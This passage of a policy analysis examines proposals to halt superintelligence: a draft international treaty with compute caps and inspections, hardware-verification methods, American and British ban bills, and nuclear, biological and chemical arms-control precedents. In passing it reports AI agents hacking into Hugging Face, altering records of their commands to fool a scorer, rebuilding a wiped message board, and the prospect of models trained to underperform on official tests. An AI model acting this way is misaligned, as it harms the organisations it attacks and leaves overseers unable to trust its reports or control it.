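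The last row conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold. The appendix's estimate for the smallest clusters is up to two years. A government acting in good faith could therefore miss the deadline, and other members would have trouble telling this from cheating.

### Research, inspection and force

Limiting compute alone would leave developers free to find better algorithms. Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each line of work as "controlled", which researchers may pursue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications,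 such as drug discovery, is unrestricted if it does not advance general capabilities.

Inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously. If someone presents credible evidence about another site, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must give access within 24 hours. Each country faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled this article, does not let the inspected country refuse.

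A government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII also lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or group if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Members must try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

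### How the halt could end

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of successes and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

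These conditions appear in the paper but not in the treaty's articles, so meeting them would not automatically end the halt. The Council would have to amend the treaty, and either the United States or China could block the amendment. A country can withdraw from the organisation with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would still be a legitimate target for Protective Actions.

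### What verifiers can see

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods for monitoring and controlling AI hardware. Verifiers could use several today, including physical inspection and power monitoring, but the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

New AI chips are easier to track than those already in circulation. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of their most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record most new chips, although China is building its own supply chain. Sales records show who first bought the chips already in circulation, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

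Customs analysis and export controls exist now, and Ansari considers a chip registry feasible in the near term. A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Even perfect tracking would not reveal what a chip was computing.

Satellites can spot large data centres by their size, heat and power lines. Electricity records also help, because one H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Both methods already exist, but they miss small clusters and cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

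Inspectors can visit a site to count chips and check serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as established but invasive. It also describes a newer idea in which an authority asks a buyer to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be difficult for a buyer who had secretly moved them.

Inspectors have more trouble determining how the chips are being used. Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to check a cluster through its network traffic, without a processor that both sides trust. As a cruder fallback, the treaty requires operators to switch off any chips whose use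 the Technical Body cannot verify, and inspectors check that they stay off. That would work with today's technology, but it would greatly harm anyone who depends on the chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for relying on human inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. They could check compliance with detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, without any new hardware. The essay suggests that detecting forbidden training this way may be "largely trivial". The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt this, since OpenAI's own staff were slow to notice it despite full access to their systems. A large training run is easier to detect, but inspectors would depend on the same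 kinds of records to find it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers intelligence gathering and whistleblowers probably the best ways to find secret projects. Both already exist. The American securities regulator, for instance, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Spies can look for hiring, chip rentals and construction. But AI research needs few chips and leaves little other physical trace, so finding nothing would not prove that a country was complying.

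*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the verifier into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. Processors in different machines could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the model or the exact number. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, so it could no longer sign anything, and might also destroy the chip. Governments could also have the second processor block forbidden training, and several states would have to approve any change to the rules.

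Such a device could measure compute, confirm a chip's approximate location and verify some facts about how a developer trained a model. It could not determine a user's intent, because a search for weaknesses in software looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The device would also provide no information about chips that lacked it.

No working version is secure enough for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and four more years before enough chips have the feature. The treaty's drafters hope retrofitting existing chips would take only one or two years once the technology is ready. Ansari thinks it would be enough if tampering left evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use, even if a determined state could still break in.

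Petrie and colleagues also consider how quickly members would have to detect cheating. In their simple model, an agreement is stable if early detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75 percent, the race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, a cheater can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If a government thinks winning would be three times as good as keeping the agreement, the expected payoff from cheating doubles and the agreement fails.

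### The costs the drafters accept

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up benefits from more capable AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the American lead, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse. This argument again depends on how likely catastrophe is, and it will not satisfy an American government that sees its lead as protection against China.

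They also accept that inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal much of what AI companies know, through hacking, bribery or ordinary staff turnover. This argument is reasonable for companies but weaker for military data centres. The treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which makes it easier for governments to sign but also makes those sites an obvious place to cheat.

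### Better algorithms and secret research

Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a little over four years from now 10²² FLOP would be enough for what takes 10²⁴ today. The unregistered 16-chip cluster could then do in about a week what now takes it two years, and its owner would not have to report the run. A single discovery can also cut the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

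One response is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival "Compute Pause Button", would have experts revise the threshold when a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. This works only for a while, because ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. The treaty therefore needs its research ban, even though the ban would be unpopular.

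The ban would be difficult to enforce. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the registration threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to test them. Inspectors could check the training code used on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods.

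Criminal penalties would also discourage most people. The researchers who can advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut their total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its former rate, the hundredfold improvement that would otherwise take four years would take about 42. This is only an illustration, and Scher calls the estimate of effort speculative.

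AI systems that do research weaken this argument considerably. Human researchers need salaries and may talk to the authorities, but someone with a capable model and some hidden chips can run many copies of it in secret. The drafters wrote in August 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. By the drafters' reasoning, governments would now have to watch how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI companies already scan users' requests for some kinds of misuse, but it would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the scanning covers everything. Scher remains uncertain whether countries could verify a research ban at all.

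### Enforcement and war

Military strikes on data centres could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent. Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance of former rivals against a shared threat. The drafters argue that states would act in self-defence with or without a treaty, and that clear rules make violations and rash attacks less likely. Racing without a treaty could also provoke a pre-emptive attack.

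The threat is more credible against a small state than against a nuclear power. A Chinese or American government whose data centre had just been bombed might well ignore its promise not to retaliate. Either country could also use its veto in the Council to block an inspection, leaving the other to act on its own intelligence or do nothing. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but if these reviews also require consensus, the attacker could veto a finding against itself.

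There would also be little time for diplomacy if a country openly broke the agreement, because the treaty lets countries keep their chips. A government with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 1,000 times the limit in 117 days, though nobody knows whether such a run would produce superintelligence. If governments had instead destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would leave much more time for diplomacy. The drafters rejected that option because it would also end most present uses of AI.

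### Abuse of central control

A government that wants to silence critics could use a system that tracks chips, reads training code and interviews researchers. Scher and colleagues list political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks, but argue that having no treaty would be worse because control over superintelligence might then fall to between one and ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several states as safeguards.

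The American and Chinese vetoes would stop either country from turning the system against the other, but they would do little for a Chinese or American researcher whose own government called unwelcome work "prohibited", or for a third country that the two Council members agreed to deprive of chips. Remote shutdown would make the problem worse. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets a foreign authority disable their hardware, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share that power.

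### Capping data-centre power instead

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes a much simpler agreement in which the United States and China would settle how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Other countries could join and might receive larger allowances to serve their own populations. The post argues that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a rough limit would delay it significantly. Companies would also save money, since their customers are still years from making full use of current models. According to the post, a slowdown would probably cause a fall in the stock market, but a managed fall now would be better than a larger one later.

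Such a cap would be far easier to verify than the treaty, because gigawatt data centres are visible from space and inspectors could check them without reading code or interviewing researchers. But the cap would restrict much less. One gigawatt can power about 1.4 million H100s at 700 watts each, ignoring cooling and other equipment. On the treaty's assumptions, those chips would pass its 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 minutes.

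The cap would therefore only slow development, whereas the treaty is a prohibition. Under the cap, developers could keep training larger models with the power they already had, and more efficient chips would give them more compute per watt. Algorithms would also keep improving. At the historical rate, developers could get three times as much from the same compute after a year and nine times as much after two, even under a complete freeze on new data centres.

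## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

A national ban needs a majority in the legislature but no agreement with a rival country. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. At about the same time, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in Britain. Neither has become law. Both would create criminal penalties, so a court might have to decide whether a particular system counts as superintelligence.

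### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill covers much more than superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a further ban on systems with "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be banned.

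| System | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence: a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanently prohibit its development and deployment |
| Any system with a precursor trait | Prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, even inside a company |
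| Any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Pause work on it, then require federal approval |

The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts quickly and having the department issue weak rules. Congress could prolong it for years by withholding the department's funding.

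Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Sanders and Casar use that phrase in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released three weeks before the full text, and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties could deter a company that would willingly pay a fine of a few billion dollars for a much larger gain.

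The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors also want export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic pause would not depend on any of these measures, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to that.

The bill is before the Senate as S. 5493 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass under a Republican majority. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and told the United Nations the day before the bill appeared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher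 Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

### The British bill

The nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, drafted Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence, monitor and restrict its precursors, and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also legally require the government to seek a global ban. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under human control, and compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

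The bill defines superintelligence as systems that can seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Since this definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, it avoids arguments about test scores, but it creates other difficulties. A hacking tool that could disable police communications might qualify even if it could do nothing else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July probably would not, because they took little from a private company and did no obvious harm to national security.

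Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time and they usually lack government support.

### Comparing systems with people

Sanders and Casar's early summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the bill itself counts a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks. This definition is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which people to compare the system with and how to count the tasks.

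Suppose a government laboratory tests a model on 100 tasks. The model beats the average adult on 80, the average professional in the relevant field on 55, and the best specialist on 25. It is superintelligent by the first two comparisons but not by the third. The result also depends on how the laboratory divides up the tasks. If it counted each branch of mathematics as a separate task and all of social work as one, a model that was good at mathematics could qualify as superintelligent without any change in its abilities.

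The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised this problem on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI and warns that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". For instance, a government could choose a comparison that outlawed the models of a company it disliked. A company could also game the rules by training its model to do badly on the official test.

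The alternative definition, a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty and is just as hard to test for safely. The treaty also sets low limits on training compute, while Sanders and Casar rely mainly on the precursor traits.

Politicians may also use "superintelligence" so loosely that it loses its specific meaning. Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and a week later the White House issued a presidential action titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). If officials use the word for any AI, a statute that bans superintelligence would have to rely entirely on its own definition.

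### Which systems of 2026 have the precursor traits

Reason and Roll Call describe five of the traits below. The sponsors' September 3 announcement named the last, subverting shutdown commands, as an ability the bill would ban.

| Trait | Evidence from 2026 | Would current systems qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August | Yes, by the sponsors' own description |
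| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The sponsors cite new viruses that people created with AI | Depends on how much help counts |
| Deceiving humans | Agents altered records of what their commands had done | Yes, if the ability alone is enough |
| Modifying its own functions | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code | Depends on what counts as a function |
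| Subverting shutdown commands | Agents rebuilt a message board that staff had wiped | Doubtful |

The evidence that today's models meet the bill's research criterion is strong but open to argument. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lawyers could argue about whether this means AI has "greatly" accelerated research. But the bill also covers systems that can "automate" research, and its sponsors said in a September press release that today's models can do so.

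Hacking is the clearest case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can use. The bill would also cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, because it applies even to systems that a company uses only internally.

Whether a model has the weapons trait depends on what counts as "uplift". Almost any capable model can explain textbook chemistry, so a useful test would have to measure how much further someone gets with the model than without it. That requires experiments with people, and someone has to decide how large a difference is dangerous.

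Deception is even harder to define narrowly. The July agents probably altered their records to fool an automatic scorer, not people. But Roll Call describes the trait as a capacity to deceive, and a chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive people. Taken literally, that description could cover nearly every modern language model, including small, harmless ones.

Self-modification could mean changing the model's weights, or just editing the software and instructions around it, which coding agents can do routinely. The evidence of resistance to shutdown is weaker, because rebuilding a message board is very different from refusing to be switched off.

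Under the pause, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could go ahead once the department approved it if it had no precursor traits, but a much smaller model with just one would be illegal to develop or even possess. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. If a court found that GLM-5.2 had a precursor trait, keeping a copy would be illegal, even for that purpose.

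### The charge that the bill would criminalise existing AI

Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies are developing now because of what they could do, rather than any harm they have done. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, which roughly means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, as well as intentional ones. The traits are so broad that an engineer might not know whether an ordinary coding model was legal. But if the law punished only intentional violations, a company could protect itself by not testing its models for the traits.

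Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is a good answer about the pause, which exempts systems trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, such as DeepSeek-V3. But it does not address the precursor traits, which apply to systems of any size.

The sponsors give a better reason for covering current models in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They note that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all said they would halt or delay development if their systems outgrew their safeguards. They cite recent cases in which all three companies' systems hacked into other companies, and present the bill as a way to hold the three to their word. On this view, some current models are already too dangerous. The new department would also supervise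 the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it.

This is a coherent defence of strict control over today's frontier models, but it does not fit well with the bill's title, which suggests a ban on something nobody has built yet. Congress could narrow the traits, for example by covering only systems that automate research without human direction. But each qualification would need its own test, and officials would again have to judge systems one by one.

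### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a very important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. Reason notes that this bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

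Even a short bill would have to distinguish ordinary programming help from an AI system that runs a whole research programme. If Congress had banned AI research with no human involvement, the ban would not have affected the work Anthropic measured in August, because Claude was not yet working fully autonomously on any of those tasks. A company could also comply by having an employee approve each step without reading it. A ban on AI leading more than a fixed share of research would be harder to evade that way, but Anthropic's 26 percent figure rests on Claude's own ratings, and a court would be unlikely to want to imprison someone on that basis.

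The narrower bill has an advantage in that it would restrict only one activity at a handful of companies and leave everyone else's use of AI alone. Inspectors would need access to those companies' records but would not have to decide whether a system was smarter than a human.

### The case for a bright line

Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot. Campaigners for prohibition believe a flat ban is easier to enforce than case-by-case judgement. An official who reviews each new system has to understand it about as well as its developer, who controls most of the evidence and has billions of dollars at stake. Under a ban, the official only has to show that a forbidden project exists, and employees and investors know in advance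 to stay away from it.

The argument is sound when the line is based on something outsiders can observe. Training compute comes fairly close. A company's records would normally show whether a training run had crossed the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the threshold is also a crude measure, because better algorithms let developers achieve more each year while staying below it, a problem that troubled MIRI's drafters too.

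Sanders had proposed an even clearer line in March. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Construction is easy to see, but the moratorium would also have blocked data centres for uses that worry nobody. The precursor traits are closer to the actual danger but much harder to apply.

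Campaigners also disagree about whether a ban should be permanent. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a conditional ban. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, which would still allow narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. Developers could build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

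This is hard control through licensing. It avoids having to define superintelligence, because the authority only has to compare a new system with existing ones. It also gives companies a reason to invest in safety research. But someone still has to decide what counts as sufficient, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes a flat ban attractive.

### Development abroad and lost benefits

Marcus thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that it fell behind. Critics made the same complaint about the data-centre moratorium in March. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (2026) that its title might as well be the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", and the Democratic senator John Fetterman called it "China First".

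The objection is strongest against a long ban that only one country observes. MIRI estimates that the American lead would last only about six months. Export controls on chips might extend it, but probably not indefinitely. A pause of a few weeks to set up basic rules would give up far less of that lead. However, the Sanders–Casar pause has no fixed length, and creating a cabinet department usually takes many months.

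Some industry leaders are open to a joint slowdown. According to the moratorium announcement, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would also stop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Sanders has urged Trump to work with President Xi on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. The disagreement with these executives is therefore partly about whether a country should restrain itself before others agree to. Casar says that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

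Britain has less to lose than the United States from acting first because it hosts much less frontier development, although Google DeepMind is based in London and could move its riskiest work elsewhere. Because Britain hosts less of this development, a British ban would also do little directly to prevent superintelligence. Its main effect would probably come from the duty to seek a global ban, which would depend on whether larger countries were persuaded.

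The benefits that would be lost are harder to estimate. Both bills would leave most narrow tools alone, restricting only those with a precursor trait. Sobel says AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine. Marcus accepts that a pause might need to last years, and he has supported an AI agency since 2023. He objects to making the ban permanent, because only another act of Congress could lift it, even if researchers worked out how to build such systems safely. The sponsors can reply that a decision this important belongs with Congress. But if a safe system could cure diseases, people would die of them while Congress delayed lifting the ban.

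### Public opinion

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. In it, 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Five percent favoured fast, unregulated development. Opinion may have changed since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

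The 64 percent combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want no superhuman AI at all. Someone in the first group might prefer Aguirre's licensing rule to the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. The figure also doesn't measure how many people would still support a ban if China carried on, or if the ban made models they already use illegal. It is good evidence that Americans want more caution, but much weaker evidence that they support any particular bill.

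The issue cuts across party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have found common cause against data centres. The Democratic senator Mark Warner called the March moratorium "idiocy". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China to end the AI race, declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

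## How earlier controls on dangerous technology fared

Supporters and critics of a ban on superintelligence both cite earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies, most often nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Biological and chemical weapons may be closer to AI in one respect, since they depend on much the same knowledge and equipment as medicines and pesticides. The mildest precedent is a 1975 conference where biologists agreed on safeguards for their own experiments.

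### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, considered how to prevent an arms race. Its advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not prevent one. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

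President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. The authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so finding one would be "an unambiguous danger signal". Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

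Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain why neither side could accept the other's sequence. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, so the Soviet Union would have revealed valuable secrets while the United States could still back out. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could reliably check on the Soviet Union.

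In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect, so nobody had the chance to comply or cheat. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet stock grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

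Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. Many American officials also saw little need for a deal because they expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the skill to use poor uranium quickly.

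Baruch insisted most on abolishing the veto. His critics thought this pointless, because if a country openly broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. The vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence matter more, because they could block the inspection that would reveal a breach.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

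The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was much less ambitious. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and received a right to civilian nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

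The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance largely by bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors work out

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments,

and compare the result with what they measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should then have 520. If inspectors find only 512, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency considers enough for a bomb. Measurements at large plants are not always that precise, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. In recent years the agency has made roughly 3,000 visits a year, to more than 1,300 sites.

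In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the original five; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty; and North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya also ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, but neither built a bomb. Inspectors had visited Iraq's declared sites for years without finding its secret ones, which were discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an additional agreement, now in force in about 140 countries, that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites.

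Inspections have not stopped states from using force against nuclear programmes. Iran hid uranium enrichment work from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for about 18 years, until 2003. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States did the same later that month. MIRI's drafters argue that states would attack a dangerous programme with or without a treaty, and this case is some evidence for their view.

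The treaty is also only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them less need for their own bombs, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, chose to dismantle them, and joined in 1991.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty did little to restrain the superpowers, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. A similar treaty for AI might stop smaller countries from building superintelligence while the United States and China carried on, so most of the danger would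 remain.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans all members alike from developing, producing or stockpiling germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation set up around 1973 that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while its laboratories worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military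 plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

Detailed evidence reached the West in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Pasechnik's defection supports Scher's view that whistleblowers are among the best ways to find secret research, but it came about 16 years after Biopreparat began.

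*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, concludes that the lack of formal verification allowed such breaches and undermined efforts to strengthen the treaty. But inspectors might not have solved the problem, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, in the same tanks that vaccine makers use. Governments negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and research into defences against germ warfare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with the difficulty of verifying limits on military AI.

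The convention has still had some effect. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, whereas several openly rely on nuclear weapons for their defence.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons and has inspectors to enforce the ban. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while officials from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The convention has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

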